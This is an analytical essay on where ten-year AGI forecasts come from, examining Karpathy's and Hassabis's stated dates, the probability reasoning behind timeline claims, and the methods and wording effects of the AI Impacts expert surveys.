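# Where ten-year AGI forecasts come from and what could justify them

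## What a date for AGI claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work. Researchers, heads of AI companies and professional forecasters often forecast when it will arrive, and people in the field call such a forecast a timeline. Current timelines differ by decades. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said "about a decade" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050.

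The dates alone don't show how far these three answers disagree, because the speakers have different machines in mind and may attach different odds to their dates.

### What the forecasters expect to arrive

Karpathy was talking about when one would hire an agent, a program that carries out work over many steps, like an employee or an intern. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a more precisely defined system, one that is commercially available, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panel forecast the year in which more than half of its members will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after the system first exists.

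Of the three speakers, Hassabis has the most demanding definition of AGI. In January 2026, in remarks that the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he defined it as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and he added physical skill. He also gives the nearest date, so differences of definition cannot explain the spread in these forecasts. If all three used the same definition, their dates would probably be further apart.

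In other cases definitions do explain a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, lists eight definitions in use, from systems that do "most economically valuable work" to AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it visibly affects society. The gaps can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains lagged by two to four decades, though Sarma and colleagues point out that software can spread much faster. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

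Surveys of AI researchers use two other terms, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They define full automation of labour as the point when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both terms, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

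Respondents in 2023 gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, although one would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The dates are still 56 years apart in the newest round of the survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording rules out that reading. The same survey could therefore be the source both for reports that researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s and for reports that they expect it in the next century.

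### What "ten years away" says about the odds

A careful forecaster has a probability distribution in mind rather than a single date. It spreads their belief over all the years in which AGI might arrive and leaves some for the possibility that it never does. To get distributions from survey respondents, Grace and colleagues asked each one for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, and averaged the curves. The median date is the year by which the probability that AGI has arrived reaches 50%.

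A median says nothing about the width of the distribution behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance on AGI by 2065, so their 2050 sits in the middle of a very wide range. It also carries a condition that is easy to lose. The experts gave 2050 as the median *if* AGI comes before 2100, and they gave only an 80% chance that it does. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the accumulated chance does not pass one half until the later 2050s. (This is rough, because it combines median answers to two separate questions.)

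A ten-year median means a 50% chance that AGI arrives within ten years. The chances for other dates depend on the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. If this rate is the same every year, at *h*, the chance that AGI has not arrived after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Setting (1 − *h*)¹⁰ equal to one half gives an *h* of about 0.067, or 6.7% a year. The chance of arrival within five years is then 1 − 0.933⁵, or about 29%, and the chance that AGI has not arrived after twenty years is (1/2)², or 25%.

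So a person who says "ten years" in this sense is also saying that AGI has about a 25% chance, or a little more, of arriving within five years and a 25% chance of taking more than twenty, though headlines usually leave out both figures.

A constant hazard rate also means that the forecaster's median stays ten years away for as long as AGI has not arrived. If five years pass without AGI, the median date moves five years later. Readers of AI forecasts like to joke about this, and one commenter under Marcus's essay compares AGI to nuclear fusion, always five to ten years off. The joke may be deserved, but a receding date does not by itself prove that the forecaster has made a mistake.

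Whether the hazard of AGI *is* constant is another matter. The assumption fits an event that strikes at random. If research accumulates, so that each year's work makes success in the following year more likely, then the hazard rises over time and the same ten-year median goes with different odds. The figures also change if the speaker means something other than a median:

| What "ten years" stands for | Added assumption | Chance within five years | Chance of still waiting after twenty |
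|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | Hazard constant at 6.7% a year | 29% | 25% |
| Median date | Hazard rises in proportion to the time elapsed | 16% | 6% |
| Best guess, as the average wait | Hazard constant at 10% a year | 41% | 12% |
| Earliest date | None | Close to zero | Unstated |
| "Not soon" | None | Low, but unstated | Unstated |

All of these readings occur in practice, sometimes for the same remark. Karpathy told Patel that when he averages it out, it feels like a decade, which sounds like a best guess. Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that AGI "remains at least a decade away", which makes ten years the earliest date. On the first reading, the chance of AGI within five years could easily be 30% or 40%, while on the second it is close to zero. Karpathy's figure also partly means "not soon", since he first spoke of a "decade of agents" in reply to people announcing the *year*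 of agents.

Whether a date counts as "not soon" depends on what other people are forecasting. When Hassabis's forecast was still five to ten years, TIME called it rather pessimistic by the standards of the industry, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had named nearer dates. A few years earlier, when AGI still seemed decades away, the same forecast would have sounded wildly optimistic.

Attaching odds to a date makes a forecast more precise, but can still leave it ambiguous. In 2025 Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the next five to ten years at "maybe" 50%, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. If he meant 50% within ten years, and the chance is the same each year until AGI arrives, that chance is 6.7% a year. If he meant 50% within five years, it is about 13% a year. On another occasion he said there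 was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. That puts his median forecast within five years if "very good" means better than even, but he did not say whether it does.

### Where the number came from

Two people can hold the same probability distribution over AGI dates for very different reasons. To judge how far to trust it, a listener has to ask who produced it, from what inputs and by what steps.

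Some forecasts come with a stated mechanism, an explicit account of how the date depends on the inputs. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI needs a training run with 1,000 times the computing power of today's largest, and that the computing power of the largest run doubles every year. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so AGI is ten years away. If it grows fourfold each year instead, AGI is five years away. Sarma and colleagues describe a family of published models that work roughly this way. The arithmetic doesn't show that more computing power is all AGI needs, and if the 1,000 is a guess, the ten years are a guess too. But a critic can see which input to dispute and calculate how correcting it would change the date.

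More often a speaker gives reasons and then a number, with no steps in between. In January 2025 Hassabis told Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025), that AI systems still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, that they were inconsistent, and that they could not invent their own scientific conjectures. He then said that AGI was "probably three to five years away". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, calls it remarkable that the number immediately follows that list, and the complaint seems fair. The same list could equally have preceded "fifteen years", and the interview gives no way to work out how much nearer AGI would be if somebody solved long-term memory. Karpathy's forecast of a decade has the same gap. He named several defects of present agents, and when Patel asked why they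 should take ten years to fix and not one or fifty, he appealed to intuition.

Other dates are bare numbers, given without any reasons, such as a respondent's answer to an online poll. Many dates were first given with reasons, but the people who repeat them leave the reasons out.

A date given without reasons can still be evidence, because people often know more than they can explain step by step. An experienced builder, for example, can estimate the cost of a job fairly well by walking through the house. But the date is informative only if the speaker would have named a different one had the evidence been different. Suppose a listener thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far, and that a certain expert would say "within ten years" 80% of the time if it is near and 40% of the time if it is far. Hearing the expert say so should raise the listener's probability that AGI is near from 50%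 to 67% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4)). If the expert would say it 80% of the time in either case, the listener's probability should stay at 50%, however eminent the expert is.

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the reviewer is sceptical of the specific numbers AI researchers give in surveys, partly because publishing papers on AI is a different skill from forecasting it. The reviewer still concludes from the answers that by 2023 a significant fraction of the field saw something like AGI as a realistic near-term possibility. The answers can support this claim, which is much weaker than a forecast of a particular date.

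Changes in a forecast can also be informative. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that when one person changes their forecast, something has changed that person's mind, whereas an average can move because different people answered. In January 2026, Hassabis said five to ten years; in October, he said two to three. Even someone who distrusts both figures can take the move toward an earlier date as weak evidence about what he has been seeing.

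How weak this evidence is depends on what else might have influenced his forecast. Tom's Guide reports that he has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously. A number chosen partly for its effect on an audience is weaker evidence about the world. Similar dates from other heads of AI companies add little support. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that their definitions differ and that agreement on a number does not prove it right. They also watch the same results and listen to one another, so five matching forecasts may be little better evidence than one.

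Forecasting a date is hardest if AGI needs discoveries that nobody can yet describe. The hypothetical forecaster above could count doublings because the example assumed a known distance to the goal. Nobody can measure the distance to such a discovery, and an expert's sense of how long one takes is based on discoveries that people eventually made.

Researchers dispute whether AGI is in that position. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 52.4% thought that AGI requires a fundamental discovery, 19.4% thought current methods sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample is small, but it does show that researchers are divided. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he leans towards thinking AGI needs "one or two"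 more big breakthroughs, though scaling up existing methods might be enough. The breakthroughs he has in mind have names, such as continual learning, the ability of a system to go on learning after its training has ended. But naming a problem does not provide a method for solving it, or show whether finding one will take two years or twenty.

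## Dates drawn from a practitioner's experience

When nobody can measure the distance to AGI, people who have spent their careers building AI systems tend to estimate it from experience. Karpathy's ten-year estimate is probably the best-known recent example, and it is unusually easy to study because Patel pressed him on how he reached it. Hassabis is a useful comparison because he has given dates often enough to show how an experienced researcher's estimate changes.

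### How Karpathy reached ten years

Karpathy had worked on AI for about 15 years when Patel interviewed him. He started at the University of Toronto, around Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and later led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. Patel first asked about the "decade of agents". Karpathy said that he used agents such as Claude and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive, but that they could not yet do an intern's work. He said they weren't intelligent enough, handled too few kinds of input, could not use a computer properly, and did not remember what someone had told them. He expected fixing these problems to take about a decade.

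When Patel asked why he had said a decade rather than one year or fifty, Karpathy said his intuition came from watching people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, seeing how those predictions turned out, and working in both research and industry. The remaining problems seemed to him tractable but difficult, and when he averaged it out, it felt like a decade.

One can reconstruct part of this reasoning. If the problems are "tractable but difficult", fifty years is too long and one year is too short. That leaves about three to thirty years, and ten is a natural choice from the middle. But five or twenty would fit the description just as well.

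The averaging is harder to follow, because Karpathy didn't say what he was averaging. Suppose he had a separate guess for each of the four defects and gave each an even chance of being solved within ten years. An agent fit to hire needs all four solved. If the solutions come independently, the chance of having them all within ten years is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, and with a constant hazard rate for each defect, the median date for having all four is more than 26 years away. If a single advance fixes all four, the chance stays at 50% and the median at ten years. The average of the four guesses is ten years in both cases, even though the median dates differ by more than 16 years.

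The ten-year forecast also refers to two different things, since Karpathy's first answer was about agents and the interview's title was about AGI, which he defines differently. He said later that he had stuck with OpenAI's original definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. People now usually exclude physical work, which he called a major concession because he guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work that someone could do from home. A good digital intern falls well short of the definition even when physical work is excluded.

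The title does match his view, though. In a post after the interview, quoted by Fortune, he applied the ten-year estimate to AGI himself and said it should count as "very bullish". But if a hireable agent and a machine that can do any job are both ten years away, the estimate is too coarse to distinguish a hard problem from a much harder one.

In one passage of the interview, Karpathy comes closer to giving a mechanism for his forecast. He had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a simple chatbot like ChatGPT. Coding agents had been little help. They kept assuming that he was writing ordinary code. For instance, they urged him to use a standard component for coordinating eight processors when he had deliberately written his own. Patel pointed out that forecasts of an explosion in AI progress rely on AI automating AI research, which seemed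 to be the kind of programming agents were worst at. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were a bit longer. He said the models were "not very good at code that has never been written before". If that weakness disappeared, his date should move closer, though he did not say by how much.

### What changed after December 2025

Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within about two months. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions were reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, which describes a post he wrote in January. He thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that by February he was saying they had barely worked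 before December and now did. His example was a dashboard for analysing video, which an agent built in 30 minutes from a description in plain English. Three months earlier it would have taken him a weekend.

The change was real but smaller than the first of those headlines suggests. That headline also claims he had called agents "useless" in October, but in the interview he had said they were very good at routine code. He also kept finding faults after December. The models made wrong assumptions and built on them, didn't ask when they were confused, and wrote a thousand lines where a hundred would do. They still needed people for direction, judgement and taste.

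Neither report contains a new AGI date from Karpathy, and nor do his later statements, so they don't establish that he has brought his date forward. In May 2026 he joined the Anthropic team that runs the main training of its models, as Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported. The announcement quoted in Lokmat Times' *OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) called the next few years "especially formative", which could fit almost any timeline. In October 2026 he wrote that the best agents could now do in weeks what had taken very experienced professionals years, and that a small sliver of professionals were watching "the curve going vertical", according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

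We can't work out a new date from his old reasoning either. In October 2025 he already expected agents to keep improving throughout the decade, so a large improvement doesn't necessarily shorten his timeline. A video dashboard is also a fairly ordinary program, and it was the models' weakness at unusual programs that had lengthened his timeline. The October 2026 post does suggest progress on harder work, but he didn't connect it to AGI. So anyone who quotes Karpathy's decade in late 2026 is quoting a year-old estimate that pointed to about 2035. That estimate was based partly on his view of the tools, which has since changed.

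### Hassabis's dates

Hassabis's earliest date for AGI came from Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him. In an April 2026 podcast summarised by The Decoder, Hassabis recalled that Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take twenty years. That points to 2030, and Hassabis said that they were "pretty much on track". Some of Hassabis's own forecasts have been earlier than 2030 and others later.

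In January 2025 Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away. In December 2025 he told Axios five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide, and he gave Kantrowitz the same range in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In May he told an audience at Stanford that AGI would come in "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year", as quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. The October estimate of two to three years comes from a profile in the Wall Street Journal's magazine, which Mint republished as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

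| When | Forecast | In calendar years | Abilities he named as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (Legg) | Twenty years | 2030 | None recorded |
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 | Reasoning, planning, long-term memory, consistency, original conjectures |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Continual learning, long-term planning, consistency |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Continual learning, memory, better use of context, long-term planning, original hypotheses |
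| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | Continual learning, long-term planning, memory, consistency |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus one | 2029–2031 | Understanding of the physical world, long-term planning, memory |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | Tom's Guide refers back to an April interview |

His definition of AGI hardly changed over this period. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, an unofficial summary of the December interview, he required all human cognitive capabilities, including invention and creativity. In January he added physical skill. In the October profile he again required the full cognitive range of the human brain.

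He has also proposed a test: train a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it makes the discovery. Reports disagree on the cutoff year and the discovery. According to The Free Press Journal, the cutoff is 1911 and the system has to derive general relativity, while according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the cutoff is 1901 and the system has to reach Einstein's 1905 results.

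The missing abilities hardly changed either. Planning is on every list from January 2025 to May 2026, and memory is on all but one. In December he thought AGI still needed "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs", meaning advances as large as the neural-network design behind today's language models, and in January he leaned the same way. Yet between January and October the earliest date in his forecast came three years closer and the latest came seven years closer. He can't have calculated those dates from the list alone. He may well have seen progress on individual abilities, which wouldn't show in a list that only names them. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to agents, which he described as a practice run for AGI.

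The size of the last revision depends on which earlier forecast it is compared with. Five to ten years in December would have become about four to nine by October because ten months had passed, so two to three is a big revision. But the profile gives his earlier figure as three to five years. If he said that in the spring, it would have become roughly two and a half to four and a half by October, and most of the revision is at the far end of the range. The Free Press Journal notes that outlets cite different earlier figures and calls the exact trajectory disputed. Compared with his January 2025 forecast, there is almost no revision, since he has returned to nearly the same calendar years.

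### Marcus's objection

Marcus compared Hassabis's January and May 2026 forecasts and joked that they came from two different men. In January, Hassabis said current systems were nowhere near inventing a theory of physics or a genre of art, and that AGI was five to ten years away. In May, he expected it around 2030. Marcus accepts the January definition of AGI and prefers the January date. He thinks AGI will not come this decade, for the reasons Hassabis gave.

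Forecasts should change with the evidence. Recent evidence has mostly favoured earlier dates, at least according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, who compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

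Todd's result makes it reasonable in general to move toward earlier dates, but it doesn't show that Hassabis's date is right. Multiplying his stated wait of two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives a range of two to nine years. That factor also comes from forecasts about months, so there is no strong reason to expect it to hold over years.

The reply also requires that something changed his mind between January and May. Better agents are the most likely candidate, but it isn't obvious how they bring a new theory of physics closer. If they do so by speeding up AI research, one could examine the steps of that argument and ask how much faster the research now goes. At Davos, Hassabis said that such a self-improvement loop could speed things up if it worked, but he wasn't sure that it could run without people.

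A forecaster who expects in May to name an earlier date in October should name the earlier date in May. So nobody, including the forecaster, should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Hassabis's remark in the October profile, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", describes a drift in one direction. A few such steps in a row can be chance, and his date did move further away during 2025, but a long run of them would mean that each step had been too small.

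But Marcus probably overstates the contradiction. Hassabis also spoke on a panel at that January meeting, where, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, the moderator reminded him that he had earlier given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. He replied that he was still on "the same kind of timeline". Fortune (2026) reports the same odds and adds that he did not expect AGI to come from models built exactly like today's. So in January his median forecast was already close to 2030.

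His definitions of AGI may explain some of the remaining difference. He told Kantrowitz five to ten years right after adding physical skill to the requirements, and said that robotics was still "way off". The moderator's wording covered only cognitive capabilities. At Stanford he spoke more loosely of "this next version of really general artificial intelligence". All three statements could be consistent if he thinks robots will lag behind, but he did not explain the difference this way.

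Hassabis's "plus or minus a year" was probably more precise than what he believed. People who use that phrase normally mean that the true date will probably fall inside the range. But if AGI had a 50% chance in January of arriving within five years, with a constant hazard rate, the chance of its arriving in 2029, 2030 or 2031 was only about 22%. *2030年AGI倒數計時？*, from the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, reports that Hassabis did think his range had narrowed a great deal compared with a few years ago. But a newsletter, The AI Corner, reports that he was at roughly 50% for 2030 again later in the year, after he had stepped back from running Google DeepMind. A 50% chance by 2030 leaves an equal chance that AGI arrives later or never.

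### When expert intuition is reliable

Neither man can fully explain his date, but that alone doesn't make it worthless. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in human judgement, while Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds without being able to say how.

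Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert notices predict particular outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A chess master meets both conditions, since similar positions recur and a bad move soon loses a piece. Long-range political forecasters meet neither. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel just as sure when the conditions aren't met.

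Forecasters get poor feedback on AGI dates. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so no forecaster has learned what the ten years before it look like. Even ordinary ten-year forecasts take a long time to check. Someone with Karpathy's 15 years in the field who had made one every year would know the outcome of about five, and those five would cover mostly the same events because their decades overlap.

The feedback that exists is also lopsided. A researcher who predicted AGI by 2020 has already been wrong in public, while one who predicted it for 2060 can't be proven wrong yet unless AGI arrives early. Someone who has watched AGI predictions for 15 years can therefore learn that people are too optimistic, but not that they are too pessimistic, even if they are. Karpathy was describing a real pattern when he told Patel that very reputable people kept getting this wrong, but it is the only pattern he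 could have observed before AGI exists.

It is less clear whether AI progress is regular, but Karpathy has some evidence that it is. He rebuilt a 1989 neural network that Yann LeCun had designed to read handwritten digits, and then modernised it. Using methods from 33 years later halved the error rate, but getting much further also required ten times as much data and longer training. He concluded that progress comes from all the factors improving at a similar pace, with none dominating, and he expects that to continue. If AI advances this way, a long career gives a person some feel for its speed.

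But he also told Patel that sudden shifts had transformed the field two or three times during his career, and his "threshold" of December 2025 looks like a smaller example. Hassabis has described how quickly an insider's sense of the time remaining can change. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), he recalled DeepMind's first attempts to train a system to play Pong from raw screen images. For months the system could not win a point, and he wondered whether the company was ten or even twenty years too early. Then the system won a point, and soon it was winning whole games.

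Experienced people also disagree about the date. Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, the research group that later merged with DeepMind. He thinks AGI is decades away, according to Fast Company Middle East, while Hassabis gave the same outlet a date of 2030. If long experience at the top of the field were enough to predict the date, their answers should be much closer.

### What self-driving cars can teach

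Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals often have real skill at some parts of their job and none at others. AI practitioners get plenty of feedback on how long a particular fix takes, how a model behaves in their own work, and how large the gap is between a good demonstration and a dependable product. Karpathy told Patel that he got a lot of his intuitions from dealing with that gap during his five years at Tesla.

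Around 2014 a friend at the company that became Waymo took him for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove itself perfectly, and he thought self-driving was very close. More than ten years later he still did not consider it finished. He explains the delay as a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He thought Tesla got through two or three nines during his five years there.

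This could supply the mechanism missing from his ten-year forecast. Two or three nines in five years is about 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. Going from a demonstration that works 90% of the time to 99.999% reliability takes four more nines, or roughly seven to ten years. Karpathy did not make this calculation, and he wasn't sure of the number of nines, but it shows how someone with his background might come to feel that a decade is about right. It also shows that the required reliability matters most. If an employer would accept an agent that is right 99.9% of the time, two more nines are enough and the wait falls to between three and five years.

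Long jobs are one reason to require more nines of reliability. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes a hundred-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. Another reason is that a single failure can do serious harm. Karpathy thinks this is true of serious software as well as driving, because one security flaw can expose the personal data of millions of people.

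Patel raised several objections to the comparison. Much of the effort in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models may already provide, so moving an agent into a new occupation might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he still saw large gaps in what the models understood. But he conceded the point about cost, since a company can copy software very cheaply, while every extra robotaxi needs a car. He also agreed that digital work is vastly easier than anything that touches the physical world. Agents should therefore take less time to arrive than self-driving cars.

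It is also unclear how long self-driving took. Even this case, the one Karpathy knew best, gives about a decade only if the count starts from the 2014 demonstration ride that impressed him. By October 2025, eleven years had passed since that ride and 39 since Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1986. Karpathy regarded both counts as unfinished because the robotaxis of the time were few and unprofitable and had people helping from remote centres, though he admitted that he did not know the details of Waymo's operation.

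Experienced people can also overestimate how long a problem will take, as Hassabis's best-known project shows. He said at Stanford that most people thought predicting the shapes of proteins was at least ten or twenty years away. DeepMind started on it in 2016 and had effectively solved it by 2020. This account of what others believed comes from the head of the company that succeeded. His general rule is that once an AI system gets a foothold on a problem, researchers can usually improve it from there.

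The two projects had different standards for success. Protein folding had a clear measure of accuracy, and a wrong prediction injured nobody. A self-driving car has to cope with every street, every day. Karpathy pictures AGI as an employee, which is closer to the car because an employer needs good work nearly all the time. Hassabis's Einstein test demands far more ability, but a system could pass it with one great discovery after any number of failed attempts.

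## Dates drawn from expert surveys

People as experienced as Hassabis and Ng can disagree by decades, so one response is to ask many researchers and combine their answers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has done this four times since 2016 with nearly the same questions. The dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour come from its 2023 survey.

The researchers calculated both years from the respondents' answers. Several steps required choices that they could reasonably have made differently, and some of those choices move the date by decades.

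### Who answers

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). After comparing a paid and an unpaid pilot group, they offered everyone $50, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

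A low response rate matters if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. The invitations described the topic only vaguely, to keep people's opinions about it from affecting whether they took part. Grace and colleagues also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. The imbalance is mild, and correcting it would probably move the overall date by only about a year.

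The shortage of people from industry, who were only 61% as likely to respond, is more worrying. Portfolio reports that the newest survey's researchers think it probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for names. These staff see new systems first, but they may also be too optimistic about their own work. Including more of them would probably make the date earlier, but not obviously more accurate.

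A different sample and an easier definition can produce a very different date. In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers that Playtech describes, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, so the median respondent expected AGI in three to five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much less than HLMI requires.

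### From three numbers to a date

Grace and colleagues put the HLMI question in two forms and assigned respondents to them at random. In the fixed-probabilities form, the respondent says how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years form, the respondent gives the chance that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most of the other questions use 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it so that they could compare the results.)

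Either form gives three points per person. The researchers fit a gamma curve, which has two adjustable parameters, to each person's points, then average the curves year by year. If three people's curves are at 10%, 50% and 90% in 2047, the group's curve is at 50%, so 2047 is the group's median date.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these steps matter. A curve with two parameters can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, and some fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Still, the group's results hardly changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points.

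How the curves are combined matters more. Averaging the years is misleading because some people answer "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. In the fixed-probabilities form, the average wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. Four "never" answers out of some 870 would be enough to produce that average. Averaging the probabilities avoids the problem, since "never" counts as a probability of zero.

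But an average probability doesn't show whether respondents are unsure or disagree with each other. The average can be 50% for a given year because everybody thinks the odds are even, or because half are almost certain that the machines will exist by then and half are almost certain that they won't. The answers on full automation look more like the second case. Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. So probably few respondents would recognise 2116 as their own view.

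Adamczewski's preferred analysis takes the median probability for each year instead of the average, and merges the answers about HLMI with those about full automation. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2047 median date came from the same respondents and answers, and the 26-year difference is probably due in large part to the merging. He has very low confidence that the median is a better way to combine answers than the average, but he is much surer that readers should see the range of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of the respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

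### Two forms of the same question

The forms were assigned at random, so the two groups should have given roughly the same date for HLMI. But counting from 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave even odds by 2040 (17 years), and the fixed-years group gave even odds by 2057 (34 years). Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and arrived at 2047.

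The raw answers in Adamczewski show the same thing more directly. Respondents who were given a probability of 50% and asked for a year put HLMI 20 years away, at the median. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The same gap appears for ordinary jobs. Asked about 2043, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace a retail salesperson by then, but about 85% of those asked to name the year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier.

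One possible explanation is that respondents treat the numbers on the form as a hint. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that it is reasonable to be unsure about all three dates, and so avoid giving any of them a very high probability. Other explanations would also fit the pattern.

The 17-year gap is longer than the period a ten-year forecast covers. Sarma and colleagues put the usual effect of such changes in wording at 10 to 15 years, which is still at least as long as that period. If a survey's results shift this much with the wording of the question, we can't use them to distinguish between AGI in ten years and AGI in twenty.

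In the fixed-probabilities form, 15% of respondents gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within seven years, and half gave it at least a 50% chance within 20 years. A ten-year forecast in 2023 was therefore on the early side, but not unusual. In the fixed-years form, the average chance respondents gave HLMI of arriving within ten years was 18%, and the median was 10%.

### Tasks and occupations

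The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is much larger than the gap between the two forms. It has appeared in every round and was 69 years in 2023. The blogger thezvi asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether respondents really expected people to have AI that does everything better than they do and then leave it unused for generations. Presumably few of them did. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates.

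Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes without settling on one. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could explain some of the 69-year gap, but respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption for it to explain all of it. They might also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

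Some evidence counts against the physical-work explanation, because many respondents evidently weren't thinking of manual trades. Before giving a date for full automation, they had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

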